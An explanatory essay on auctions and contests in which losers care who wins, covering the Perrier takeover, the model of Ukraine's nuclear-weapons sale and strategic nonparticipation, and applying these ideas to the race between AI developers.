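# Racing to Stop a Feared Rival from Winning: Auctions, Contests and AI Development When It Matters Who Wins

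## What it means to care who wins

Unlike losing bidders in a textbook auction, losers in many real competitions have reason to care who wins. A firm that fails to get a patent may lose little if a small company buys it and a great deal if its main competitor does. Economists call this effect an identity-dependent externality, meaning that how much a losing participant gains or loses depends on who wins. It gives participants a reason to spend money to keep a prize from someone else, even if they hardly want it themselves. Economists worked out the theory for auctions in the 1990s, and the same reasoning now appears in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and governments say they cannot slow down because a worse developer would overtake them.

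### The fight for Perrier

*Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) opens with a standard example, the takeover battle for Source Perrier, the French mineral water bottler. BSN, a French food conglomerate, and the Agnelli group, the Italian owner of Fiat, fought bitterly for control. After months of fighting, BSN proposed that Perrier go to Nestlé, its powerful Swiss rival in the food business. According to *The Economist*, which Jehiel and Moldovanu cite, the head of BSN feared the Agnellis more than Nestlé. BSN then committed itself to staying out by selling its minority stake in Perrier to Nestlé.

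It got the winner it preferred. In March 1992, Nestlé and its banking partner raised their bid from $2.3 billion to about $2.6 billion, and the Agnellis dropped their competing offer and agreed to sell their stake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$2.6-Billion Nestle Bid Ends Battle for Perrier* (1992).

BSN had another motive besides fear. The European Commission's competition ruling on the deal, *Commission Decision of 22 July 1992* (1992), records that on 30 January 1992 Nestlé had agreed to sell BSN one of Perrier's best sources, Volvic, if Nestlé won control of Perrier. Nestlé made the promise to win BSN's support, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Passion for Perrier Adds Fizz to European Merger Boom* (1992). Jackson (1992), in *Brands must flow in water deal*, called Volvic BSN's "consolation prize".

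The European Commission also gave a less flattering explanation of BSN's fear. Nestlé, Perrier and BSN had been raising their prices in parallel for years. Perrier had more spare capacity than the other two, and an owner from outside the water business might have used it to disrupt the market. The Commission therefore described the joint resistance to the Agnelli bid as a way of deterring entry. It let Nestlé transfer Volvic to BSN only after Nestlé had sold a new competitor enough water sources to bottle 3,000 million litres a year.

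Both accounts fit the same theory. An Agnelli victory would have harmed BSN more than a Nestlé victory, and the promise of Volvic increased the difference. But if the Commission was right, BSN feared competition that would have been good for people who buy water. Harm to a participant doesn't by itself show that anyone else should want to prevent it.

### Stand-alone value, harm and stake

Two quantities describe such a situation. The stand-alone value, v_i, is what winning is worth to participant i, leaving aside what happens if someone else wins. The harm, h_ij, is the loss that j suffers if i wins (Jehiel and Moldovanu write it as alpha_ij). Both are measured against the case in which nobody gets the prize. For a patented invention, Jehiel and Moldovanu take the harm to be j's profit before the invention appears minus j's profit once i owns it. If i wins and pays a price p, then i ends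 up with v_i − p and every other participant j ends up with −h_ij.

Suppose a bidder with a stand-alone value of 10 faces two rivals, A and B. It loses 30 if A wins and 5 if B wins. If it expects A to win when it gives up, giving up leaves it at −30 and winning at price p leaves it at 10 − p, so winning is better at any price below 40. If it expects B to win instead, giving up leaves it at −5, so it should stop at 15. The bidder's limit changes only because it expects a different rival to win.

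This top price is the bidder's stake, which is its stand-alone value plus the harm it expects if it does not win. A bidder unsure which rival would win instead can weight each harm by its probability. If A would win with probability q and B otherwise, the stake is 10 + 30q + 5(1 − q), or 15 + 25q. At even odds, the stake is 27.5.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, conclude that the ordinary notion of a bidder's "value" is not well defined when bidders care who wins. In a standard second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a bidder can safely bid what the object is worth to it and ignore everyone else. A bidder who cares who wins must first consider who would win if it lost.

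Most of a stake of 40 is a payment for pre-emption, which means keeping a rival from getting the prize. A bidder who pays the full 40 ends up at −30, the same as if A had won. At a lower price the bidder does better than that, but may still end up with a loss.

The harm from losing need not depend on which rival wins. If any rival's victory would harm the bidder by 20, its top price is 30 whichever rival it expects to win. Such a bidder will still pay extra to avoid losing, but it has no favourite among its rivals and would never do what BSN did. Jehiel and Moldovanu observe that earlier work on patent licensing mostly assumed this anonymous kind of harm, and that studies of unequal firms usually considered only two. With two participants the distinction disappears, because each has only one rival. Many models of an AI race have just two developers, so in them the rival's identity can affect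 only the size of the harm.

The effect can also be a benefit, and it often comes from what happens after the sale. *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (2011) notes that among competitors or collaborators in a market, it matters whether a friend or an enemy wins. In one of its examples, a seller auctions two items one after the other. Player 1 values each item at 5 and the pair at 10. Player 2 values one item at 4 and has no use for a second. If player 1 wins the first item, player 2 still wants the other and drives its price up to 4. If player 2 wins the first, player 1 gets the second for nothing. Player 1 therefore gains 4 in the second auction if player 2 wins the first.

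### Why staying away is no escape

How much each bidder will pay depends on who it expects to win, but who wins also depends on how much each will pay. Economists usually resolve this circularity with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each participant, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own.

Leave B out of the example, and suppose that A also has a stand-alone value of 10 and would lose 5 if the bidder won. The bidder's stake is then 40 and A's is 15. Both submit sealed bids in whole numbers, the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. It is a Nash equilibrium for the bidder to offer 15 and for A to offer 14:

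- The bidder wins and ends up at −5. If it cut its offer to 14, it would save 1 but run an even chance of ending up at −30.
- A loses and also ends up at −5. To win outright it would have to offer 16, which would leave it at −6.

So the bidder pays 15 for something it values at 10, and has no reason to regret it. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that with three or more bidders, the same auction can have several equilibria with different winners and prices, because more than one set of expectations can prove correct.

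A bidder's outside option is what it gets by not taking part in the auction. Auction theory normally treats this as fixed, but here it depends on the rules of the sale and on what everyone else does. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) explains this in a model prompted by the arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. Buyers cannot "escape to the moon", as the paper puts it, because a bidder who stays out of a ruinous auction still suffers the harm if A wins.

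Jehiel and Moldovanu note that staying away from an auction is the same as turning up and bidding nothing when there are no externalities, but that with externalities a bidder's absence can change how the others bid, and so who wins. That is why it mattered that BSN sold its shares instead of just promising not to bid, since it could easily have taken back a promise.

In the usual auction only the winner pays, whereas in a contest all participants spend effort or money that the losers do not get back. A patent race is a contest, and AI development mostly is too. A company that has spent billions on computer chips and researchers cannot recover the money if a competitor wins.

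### A careful leader and the rival behind it

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He also writes that building the technology too fast is reckless, but that not building it deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers.

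In auction terms, the leader in a race could ease off, giving up some speed, and so some chance of winning, for more safety. But it fears the harm that would follow if a laggard overtook it. The central questions are when that fear is strong enough to keep a careful leader from easing off, and whether it is then a good reason to race.

The fight for Perrier is an imperfect guide to AI development. Overbidding for a water company costs the bidder money, but an AI developer in a hurry also sacrifices some safety by testing less and releasing sooner, and if a disaster follows, everyone suffers. A leader who races out of fear also looks more dangerous to the laggard, who then has more reason to race too.

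A leader may fear a rival for two different reasons. One is that the rival is reckless, so its AI is likely to cause a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the main ground for this fear. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, so developers who drop safety may get there first. If that is true, a leader who slows down is more likely to lose to a careless developer than to a careful one, and its stake is closer to 40 than to 15. The fear also assumes that careful development makes a disaster less likely. Amodei (2026) supports this assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and, where necessary, hold back their models.

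A hostile rival is feared for what it would do with an AI that works. China is usually described as this kind of rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that both Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian states do. It also reports that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress called for a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

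Fear of a reckless rival and fear of a hostile one call for different remedies. A disaster caused by a reckless rival would hit the rival too, so a rival convinced of the danger has its own reasons to be careful. The leader can also reduce the harm by sharing its safety methods. Sharing them with a hostile rival could make things worse, because the harm comes from that rival's success. A rival can be both reckless and hostile. Models of AI races use a separate measure for each fear. They give each developer a safety level, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, and a number for enmity, which measures how bad a rival's success would be.

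Political arguments tend to blur the difference between wanting to win and fearing a rival's victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. As a rough illustration, suppose that racing brings certain victory with a 10% chance of disaster, that easing off brings certain defeat by a rival whose AI is safe, and that winning has no value in itself. Racing then makes sense only if defeat is at least a tenth as bad as the disaster, which is a strong claim about the rival if the disaster is human extinction.

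### What the evidence can show

No single kind of evidence can settle whether such a fear justifies racing. Mathematical models are good at finding the condition the answer depends on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when each firm's capabilities are hidden from the other. Nobody can learn from the model how high the risk really is, or how much real firms know about each other.

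Laboratory experiments test whether people behave as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The researchers wanted to know whether people respond to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, the main finding was that falling behind pushed participants toward unsafe development. Because the researchers set the payoffs, they know exactly what each player stood to gain or lose, which nobody knows about a real AI company. But no experiment can put a real catastrophe at stake.

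The Allies' race against a feared German atomic bomb had real stakes, and historians can now compare what the Allies feared with what Germany was doing. But it is one case, and a wartime bomb project differs from a commercial industry in many ways.

Company documents are good evidence of what a company said and promised on a given date, but weaker evidence of why. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. His concern can still be sincere, but a leader may have commercial reasons to want a slower race as well as fears about safety, much as BSN had both Volvic and the Agnellis to think about. It is hard to distinguish these motives using public statements.

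Published arguments for and against racing add few new facts. They are most useful for making premises explicit, such as that careless development is faster, or that the feared rival would win if the leader slowed down. The case for racing depends heavily on the second premise, which is about a particular rival at a particular time, so it can be true one year and false the next.

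## The nuclear weapons model: how a seller profits from fear

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, with 176 intercontinental missiles and about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined (Pifer, *The Trilateral Process*, 2011). Russia and the United States hardly needed more weapons, but they paid Ukraine a good deal of money to get rid of these. In a 1996 model, Jehiel and colleagues showed how an owner can earn more by keeping an object off the market than by selling it, if enough possible buyers fear who might get it.

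### What Ukraine received

The payments began with an American pledge of $175 million under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress had set up to help dismantle Soviet weapons. For 1994, Jehiel and colleagues count $350 million in economic aid and $350 million for dismantling, plus $200 million from President Clinton. They also assume that Russia cancelled around $900 million of Ukrainian debt. Ukraine was asking for $3 billion in total.

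Pifer confirms the American figures but gives a much lower Russian one. In January 1994, the United States promised at least $175 million, and by March it planned to give $700 million, counting both kinds of aid. Clinton announced the extra $200 million in November, for the 1995 fiscal year. But Russia and Ukraine agreed on a debt write-off of only $400–520 million. The write-off probably cost Russia less than that, because Ukraine's economy was collapsing and the American negotiator Strobe Talbott thought Russia had little prospect of collecting the money. However, the 1996 figures leave out the fuel rods that Russia sent for Ukraine's nuclear power stations to make up for the uranium in the strategic warheads.

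So fear explains only part of what Ukraine received. The fuel and the debt relief paid for uranium that Ukraine was giving up, and the Nunn-Lugar money helped cover the cost of destroying missiles, bombers and silos.

Jehiel and colleagues also mention a smaller, clearer case. In 1994 the United States lifted a year-old embargo on satellite exports to China in return for China's promise not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries. The United States did not get any missiles itself.

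### A threat for every buyer who stays away

The model has one seller, one indivisible object and several buyers. Each buyer i has a stand-alone value v_i, and if it wins, each other buyer j suffers a harm h_ij. To begin with, everyone knows all these numbers. Jehiel and colleagues look for the procedure that earns the seller the most out of every procedure it could possibly use. Any such procedure has three steps:

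1. The seller announces the rules and binds itself to them.
2. All the buyers decide at the same time whether to take part.
3. The seller applies the rules to whichever buyers have turned up.

The seller cannot take money from a buyer who stays away or make that buyer accept the object. But the seller can give the object to someone else, which will still harm the absent buyer.

Under the seller's best procedure, if exactly one buyer stays away, the seller gives the object to the rival that buyer fears most. To prevent this, a buyer will pay any amount up to the largest harm that any rival's victory could do to it. The bidder in the first section had a stake between 15 and 40, depending on how likely its more feared rival, A, was to win in its place. A seller who can choose the winner can make A certain to win if the bidder stays away, which raises the stake to 40.

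Television advertising offers a mild version of the same threat. *The Role of Outside Options in Auction Design* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2007) reports that German broadcasters sold advertising slots by category during the football World Cup, so that only brewers, for example, could buy a particular slot. A brewer that turned down the slot knew that a competitor would get it.

If every buyer takes part, the seller looks at each possible winner and compares its value with the total harm that its victory would do to the others. There are two cases:

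- If at least one buyer's value is larger than the harm it would cause, the seller sells to the buyer with the largest surplus. The winner pays its value plus its own worst fear. Each loser pays its worst fear minus the harm that it actually suffers.
- If every buyer would cause more harm than the object is worth to it, the seller keeps the object, and each buyer pays its whole worst fear.

Write H_i for buyer i's worst fear, which is the largest h_ji over all its rivals j. Write W for the largest surplus that any sale could create, which is the highest value of v_i minus the sum of the harms h_ij. The seller's revenue is then

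H_1 + H_2 + … + H_n + max(0, W).

Kodritsch (2011) points out in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities* that the seller collects the entire surplus from the sale, plus what the buyers would pay to avoid the outcomes they fear most.

No procedure can earn the seller more. A buyer can always stay away, and the worst that can then happen to it is its worst fear, so it will never agree to rules that leave it worse off than that. The seller can therefore earn at most the sum of the buyers' worst fears plus any surplus the best sale creates, and this procedure collects all of it.

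### One weapon and three countries

Suppose countries A and B have no use for a nuclear weapon, while C values it at 2. If C got it, A would lose 5 and B would lose 4. No country would lose anything if A or B got it.

If C won the weapon, it would gain 2, while A and B would lose a total of 9, so the seller keeps it. The seller collects 5 from A and 4 from B, earning 9 without selling anything. C pays nothing because it has nothing to fear. The seller could earn just as much by handing the weapon to A or B, but only if the weapon costs nothing to maintain. Jehiel and colleagues cite an estimate that a working arsenal would have cost Ukraine more than $5 billion a year.

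The price barely depends on how much C wants the weapon. If C valued it at 0.1, A and B would still pay 9, as long as C would accept the weapon if offered it. The seller would sell to C only if C valued the weapon above 9. If C valued it at 12, C would pay 12, and A and B would pay nothing because they would be suffering the harm they feared.

With C's value at 2, the rules work like this:

| Who takes part | Who gets the weapon | A pays | B pays | C pays |
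|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Nobody | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| B and C | C | – | 0 | 2 |
| A and C | C | 0 | – | 2 |
| A and B | A | 0 | 0 | – |
| C alone | C | – | – | 2 |

Before the seller adjusts the payments, A loses the same amount whether or not it takes part. If B and C both take part, A pays 5 if it joins them and suffers harm of 5 if it doesn't. If C takes part but B doesn't, C gets the weapon and A loses 5. If C stays away, A loses nothing. The seller breaks these ties by taking one cent off A's bill, or by paying A one cent where the bill is zero. A is now slightly better off taking part, whatever B and C do.

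Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. The prediction is much firmer than one based on an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because A doesn't need to guess what the others will do. The seller can arrange this for any number of buyers. For each possible group of participants, it works out what each member would have suffered by staying away, and sets that member's charge so that taking part is one cent better. For some groups this means paying a buyer to take part, but never when all the buyers do.

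An ordinary auction, in which only the winner pays, would earn the seller much less. C would bid up to 2, so either A or B could keep the weapon from C for about 2. Each would rather pay that than let C win, but if one pays, the other is safe for free, so each hopes the other will do it. The seller earns about 2, and if A and B both hold back for too long, C gets the weapon. Under the optimal rules, neither can rely on the other. If either stays away, C gets the weapon even if the other is willing to pay, so A and B each have to buy their own protection.

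Economists would call this outcome efficient, because no other has a higher total value for the seller and the three countries together. But A and B end up just as badly off as if C had got the weapon. The seller takes the whole benefit of preventing the harm, much as a protection racket does.

### When buyers keep secrets

A real seller doesn't know exactly how much each buyer wants the object, or how dangerous each buyer would be with it. Jehiel and colleagues therefore also study a version in which each buyer alone knows how much it values the object and how much harm it would do to the others if it won. For simplicity, they now assume that a winner does the same harm to every loser. With nuclear weapons, this harm would depend on how likely the buyer is to use them or pass them on.

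In the paper's example with two buyers, each buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as is the harm the buyer would cause, so the average harm is 1/2. The seller's best reserve price (the lowest price at which it will sell) is 3/4, compared with 1/2 if there were no harms.

The reserve price goes up because the seller is also selling protection to the loser. If a buyer whose value is too low to win stays away, its rival gets the object for certain, and the buyer's expected harm is 1/2. If the buyer takes part, the rival gets the object only if the rival's value is above 3/4. That has a 1/4 chance, so the expected harm falls to 1/8. The buyer will pay the difference, 3/8, to take part. If the reserve price were only 1/2, the rival would win half the time, and the buyer would pay only 1/4.

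Every buyer therefore pays at least 3/8, even if the object is worthless to it. The seller's average revenue is 107/96, or about 1.11, compared with 5/12, or about 0.42, in the best auction without harms. Nearly all of the 1.11 comes from fear, since the seller could collect 1 in total by promising never to sell and charging each buyer 1/2. The possibility of a sale adds only about 0.11.

With secrets, the result is no longer always efficient, and it can go wrong in both directions:

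- **Too few sales.** Suppose the keener buyer values the object at 0.7 and would do harm of only 0.1. A sale would create a surplus of 0.6, but the seller refuses because 0.7 is below the reserve price. This is the familiar behaviour of a monopolist, who sells less in order to charge more.
- **Too many sales.** Suppose instead that the keener buyer's value is 0.8 and it would do harm of 0.95. The seller sells, although the two buyers and the seller together lose 0.15.

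The second mistake happens because the seller cannot learn how dangerous a buyer is by asking. The harm would fall on someone else, so the buyer will give whatever answer improves its chances or lowers its bill. Jehiel and colleagues prove that, under any rules that give buyers a reason to be truthful, a buyer's chance of winning cannot depend on what it says about the harm it would do. In this example the seller can only use the average harm, so a reckless buyer is as likely to win as a careful one with the same value.

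### Later work on harms and threats

In *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1999), each buyer also has secret information about how much it would suffer if each rival won. This makes the problem much harder, because the seller faces a list of secret numbers for each buyer. The paper solves it for a narrower class of auctions, in which each buyer submits a single bid and the seller treats all buyers alike and always sells.

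If the buyers' circumstances are also similar enough, the best of these is a second-price auction. Each buyer bids its own value plus the average harm it would suffer from a rival's victory, which is its stake when every rival is equally likely to win. If all the externalities are harms, the losers pay nothing, because the seller is going to sell anyway and has no protection to offer them. In the 1996 model, by contrast, the seller could charge buyers who got nothing because it was free to keep the object.

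In a shopping mall, externalities are often benefits, because a popular shop brings in customers for its neighbours. *An optimal auction with identity-dependent externalities* (Aseff and Chade, 2008) applies its model to a mall developer. The seller has several identical units, and each buyer wants one. A buyer's chance of getting a unit rises with the externalities it creates for others and with those it enjoys itself. As in the 1996 model, the result may be inefficient.

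In every version of the 1996 model, threats change how much buyers pay but not who gets the object. Figueroa and Skreta show that this no longer holds when the harm a buyer would suffer depends on its own secret information. In their example, a small company has an invention that it cannot use itself. A large firm would gain $500,000 from it if the firm's costs were as low as possible and nothing if they were as high as possible, and only the firm knows its costs. The small company does best by asking for $250,000. The firm accepts half the time, so the company earns $125,000 on average, and the other half of the time a useful invention goes unused.

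Suppose the company can also give the invention away to everyone. Giving it away would help the firm slightly if the firm's costs were very low, but hurt it badly if they were high. The company announces that it will toss a coin if the firm refuses to buy, and give the invention away if the coin lands heads. It can now charge $450,000, and the firm always accepts. Even a firm that gains nothing from the invention will pay, because refusing would cost it $450,000 on average. The threat more than triples the company's revenue and also ends the waste.

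A threat can also make the outcome worse. In *The role of optimal threats in auction design*, Figueroa and Skreta (2009) find that the most profitable sale is sometimes efficient, but sometimes gives buyers the object more often than is efficient. In their 2007 version, they say that such overselling cannot happen in the 1996 model. That is true when the seller knows the harms, but overselling can happen when each buyer alone knows the harm it would do, as the example of the buyer with a value of 0.8 showed.

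### How well the model fits Ukraine

Jehiel and colleagues claim only that their result adds an economic element to Ukraine's strategy. The model explains why countries that didn't want the weapons would pay, and why the owner could profit by getting rid of them, but it fits the details of the negotiations less well.

In the model, the seller threatens to sell to the wrong buyer, but in Pifer's account, Ukraine's bargaining power came from its ability to keep the weapons or delay their removal. The United States wanted Russia to be the only nuclear power in the former Soviet Union. Russia refused to bring into force START I, a treaty that cut U.S. and Russian long-range weapons, until Ukraine had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. So the buyers were afraid of the seller itself, whereas the model treats an unsold object as harmless.

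*When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu, 2006) also allows for externalities between the seller and the buyers. In its model, the seller may destroy an unsold object, or threaten to destroy it if a buyer does not take part. This is closer to what happened, since Ukraine blew up its silos, cut up bombers and sent the warheads to Russia for dismantling.

Ukraine's threat to keep the weapons was also weaker than it looked. Soon after independence, according to Pifer, Ukrainian officials and missile officers concluded that an independent nuclear force would cost billions of dollars and that many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their working lives before 2000. The government did not publish these findings, perhaps because they would have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position. The model does not cover this kind of bluff because it assumes the seller has no private information.

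#### Keeping promises and threats

The seller in the model must be able to commit to its threats, as the example of the three countries shows. If A refuses to pay, the seller is supposed to sell the weapon to C for 2. But B would pay up to 4 to prevent that sale, so the seller would do better to break its word and take B's money. If A expects this, it can safely refuse and leave B to pay.

The seller faces a second temptation after A and B have both paid. It has their 9 and still has the weapon, so it could also accept C's standing offer of 2. If A and B expect it to do so, they won't pay in the first place.

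Jehiel and colleagues acknowledge that the seller's profit depends on threats the seller may not want to carry out when the time comes. Ordinary sellers find it hard to stick to much milder rules. Skreta (2013) observes in *Optimal Auction Design under Non-Commitment* that they seldom take unsold goods off the market permanently, and that houses, used cars and works of art are offered again in later auctions. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) find that a seller that keeps its costs secret cannot credibly earn the maximum revenue from any auction in which everyone bids only once, but can in an English auction, where the price rises until one bidder is left.

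Ukraine could overcome the second temptation because a country cannot sell a warhead that no longer exists. It also didn't have to trust the buyers to pay at the end, because Russia sent fuel rods back while trains took the warheads to Russia. The shipments began in early 1994, and the last warheads left on 31 May 1996. When China agreed not to export its missiles, it couldn't give as reliable a guarantee, because it could always build more.

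AI development has no equivalent seller who can collect a payment from every frightened developer in return for keeping advanced AI from all of them. A leading developer that wants nobody to win for now needs an agreement with its rivals, each of which can keep building.

#### Buyers who work together

The seller's profit also depends on the buyers not acting together. If A, B and C all agreed to ignore the sale, A would save 5 and B would save 4. Jehiel and colleagues argue that such a pact would fail if the buyers could not pay each other, because once the others had promised to stay away, any one buyer could come alone and get the object for slightly less than its value to that buyer.

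Side payments change this. A and B could offer C a little more than 2 to stay away, which is more than C could gain even if the seller gave it the weapon for free. The seller would then have nobody to threaten A and B with, and they would pay about 2 in total instead of 9. The seller could respond by offering C money to come back. Jehiel and colleagues find that buyers can usually form a pact that defeats a given set of rules, but a seller who anticipates a given pact can set rules that break it. They think some agreement between the United States and Russia was likely, but find it harder to imagine the United States paying Middle Eastern countries not to buy.

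The United States and Russia did work together. Pifer reports that Russia understood the United States shared its goal, and that in late 1993 it largely let Washington lead in pressing Ukraine. When Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of money to make the fuel rods, the United States advanced it $60 million. The buyers also made threats of their own, which they cannot do in the model. On 12 January 1994, two days before the signing, Ukraine's president Leonid Kravchuk was having second thoughts, and Clinton warned him in Kyiv that backing out could seriously damage relations with the United States.

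#### Payment in promises

Ukraine wanted security guarantees as well as money. The model leaves out the guarantees because its buyers pay only in cash. American officials did not want a treaty that the Senate would have to approve, so they offered "assurances", which were not legally binding and mostly repeated commitments the United States had already made. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance", so the American delegation, according to Pifer, stated for the record that the word was to have the weaker meaning.

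The United States, Russia and Britain gave these assurances in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. In *25 years after Ukraine denuclearized, Russian aggression continues to rise*, Talbott and Tennis recall that the three countries promised to respect Ukraine's borders, independence and sovereignty. Unlike a cash payment, a promise of this kind is worth something only if the buyer goes on keeping it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, long after Ukraine had given up the weapons that made Russia willing to bargain.

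## Bidding to keep a rival out, and when staying out is better

In an ordinary auction, the seller takes the highest bid without making the threats that raised so much money in the nuclear weapons model, but fear of a rival still pushes up the price. In *Strategic Nonparticipation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu study sealed-bid auctions in which the winner pays its own bid, and all bidders know how much each values winning and how much each would be harmed if a rival won. They find that a bidder who fears a rival can sometimes do better by staying out of the auction, even though staying out doesn't protect it from the winner.

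### Two bidders

With only two bidders, the one with the larger stake wins, even if it values the object less, and pays about as much as the other's stake. Suppose bidder 1 values the object at 10 and would lose 2 if bidder 2 won, while bidder 2 values it at 3 but would lose 12 if bidder 1 won. Their stakes are 10 + 2 = 12 and 3 + 12 = 15. Bidder 2 wins and pays about 12 for something worth 3 to it. That leaves it at about −9, which is better than the −12 it would get if bidder 1 won.

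This result is the better of the two possible sales. If bidder 2 wins, the seller and the two bidders together gain 3 − 2 = 1. If bidder 1 wins, they lose 2. Selling to the bidder with the larger stake is always better than selling to the other, because v_2 + h_12 > v_1 + h_21 is the same condition as v_2 − h_21 > v_1 − h_12. It may still be better not to sell at all. With three or more bidders, even this limited guarantee usually fails, as Jehiel and Moldovanu point out in their 2005 survey.

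Companies do seem to bid more than a deal is worth in itself. *Auctions with Downstream Interaction among Buyers* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2000) quotes a report in *The Economist* about an order for engines for Singapore Airlines' Boeing 777s. Pratt & Whitney and General Electric were ready to take a loss to get the order, and when Rolls-Royce won it, they assumed it had accepted a bigger loss. Jehiel and Moldovanu's explanation is that a company that loses such a prestigious order starts at a disadvantage when competing for the next one.

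The same paper looks at two bidders who keep their values secret. Suppose each would lose 20 if the other won, and the seller holds a second-price auction with a reserve price of 50. A bidder that values the object at exactly 50 bids 70, but one that values it at 49 makes no serious bid. If its rival makes no serious bid either, the object goes unsold and neither loses anything. If its rival does, that bid is at least 70, and beating it would leave the bidder at −21 at best, instead of −20. So nobody bids between 50 and 70. The seller can gain by setting a low reserve price, sometimes even below what the object is worth to the seller, because making a sale more likely frightens the bidders into offering more.

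### Two enemies and a third bidder

With three bidders, the outcome can depend entirely on what they expect each other to do. Suppose all three value the object at 1. Bidders 1 and 2 would each lose 10 if the other won, but only 3 if bidder 3 won. Bidder 3 would lose 5 if either of them won.

In one equilibrium, bidders 1 and 2 each expect the other to win if they give up. Their stakes are then 11, and both bid just under that. Bidder 3 drops out at about 6, the most it would pay to stop either of them. A coin toss decides between the two enemies, but both end up at about −10, because the winner pays about 11 for something worth 1 and the loser suffers a harm of 10. Bidder 3 ends up at −5.

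In the other equilibrium, bidders 1 and 2 both expect bidder 3 to win. Each has a stake of only 4, so they bid 4 and bidder 3 wins by bidding slightly more. All three end up at about −3. Neither enemy wants to bid more, because winning at a price above 4 would leave it with less than −3. Bidder 3 doesn't want to bid less, because it would risk losing 5.

Bidders 1 and 2 would be much better off in the second equilibrium, but neither can move to it alone while the other is bidding 11. A bidder that cut its bid to 4 would lose the object to its enemy. The seller prefers the first equilibrium because it brings in 11 instead of 4.

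Jehiel and Moldovanu then add an earlier stage, in which all the bidders decide simultaneously whether to enter the auction, and everyone sees who has entered before bidding. The three bidders can no longer all enter and bid 11, because if bidder 1 expected that, it would stay out and leave bidder 2 to face bidder 3. Bidder 3's stake against bidder 2 is 6, and bidder 2's stake against bidder 3 is 4, so bidder 3 would win at about 4. Bidder 1 would end up at −3 instead of −10. With the entry stage, the price is always about 4.

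### A winner that should have stayed away

In the last example there was a peaceful equilibrium even with everyone present. In other cases a bidder's presence rules one out. Again, let all three bidders value the object at 1, but with these harms:

| Winner | Harm to bidder 1 | Harm to bidder 2 | Harm to bidder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | – | 2 | 8 |
| Bidder 2 | 5 | – | 3 |
| Bidder 3 | 10 | 4 | – |

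If all three take part, bidder 1 always wins and pays at least 9. Bidder 3 will pay up to 9 to stop bidder 1, while bidder 1 will pay up to 11 to stop bidder 3. So bidder 1 pays about 9 and ends up at −8.

If bidder 1 stays out, bidder 2 has a stake of 5 against bidder 3, and bidder 3 has a stake of 4 against bidder 2. Bidder 2 wins and pays about 4. Bidder 1 suffers a harm of 5, which is better than the −8 it would end up with by winning.

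| | Price | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three bid, and 1 wins | 9 | −8 | −2 | −8 |
| Bidder 1 stays out, and 2 wins | 4 | −5 | −3 | −3 |

Bidder 3 bid high only because it feared bidder 1, and bidder 1 then had to bid even higher to keep the object from bidder 3. Once bidder 1 withdraws, bidder 3 has much less reason to bid high. It gains even more from the withdrawal than bidder 1 does, and most of this comes from the seller, who loses 5.

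Bidder 1 can't just turn up and bid nothing, because it would be tempted to outbid bidder 2. If bidder 2 were about to win at 4, bidder 1 could bid a cent more and end up at about −3 instead of −5. Bidder 3 knows this and would pay up to 9 to keep bidder 1 from winning. Bidder 1 would then bid to stop bidder 3.

Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this with the winner's curse, which arises in auctions for things like oil fields, whose true value nobody knows. The winner tends to be whoever overestimated the value most, so a sensible bidder bids less. Bidder 1, by contrast, makes no mistake, and bidding less would make matters worse by letting bidder 3 win. It can escape the problem only by committing, before the bidding starts, to stay out.

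An expected loser can also do better by staying out. Keep the harms of 10 and 8 between bidders 1 and 3, but suppose that bidder 1's victory would also harm bidder 2 by 4, bidder 2's victory would harm bidder 1 by 2 and bidder 3 by 5, and bidder 3's victory would also harm bidder 2 by 3. If everyone bids, bidder 1 wins at 9 and bidder 3 ends up at −8. If bidder 3 withdraws, bidder 1 no longer has much to fear, bidder 2 outbids it at about 3, and bidder 3 loses only 5. All three bidders gain from the withdrawal, and only the seller loses. Jehiel and Moldovanu think this pattern best fits *The Economist*'s account of Perrier, with BSN as the expected loser.

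### What a withdrawal needs

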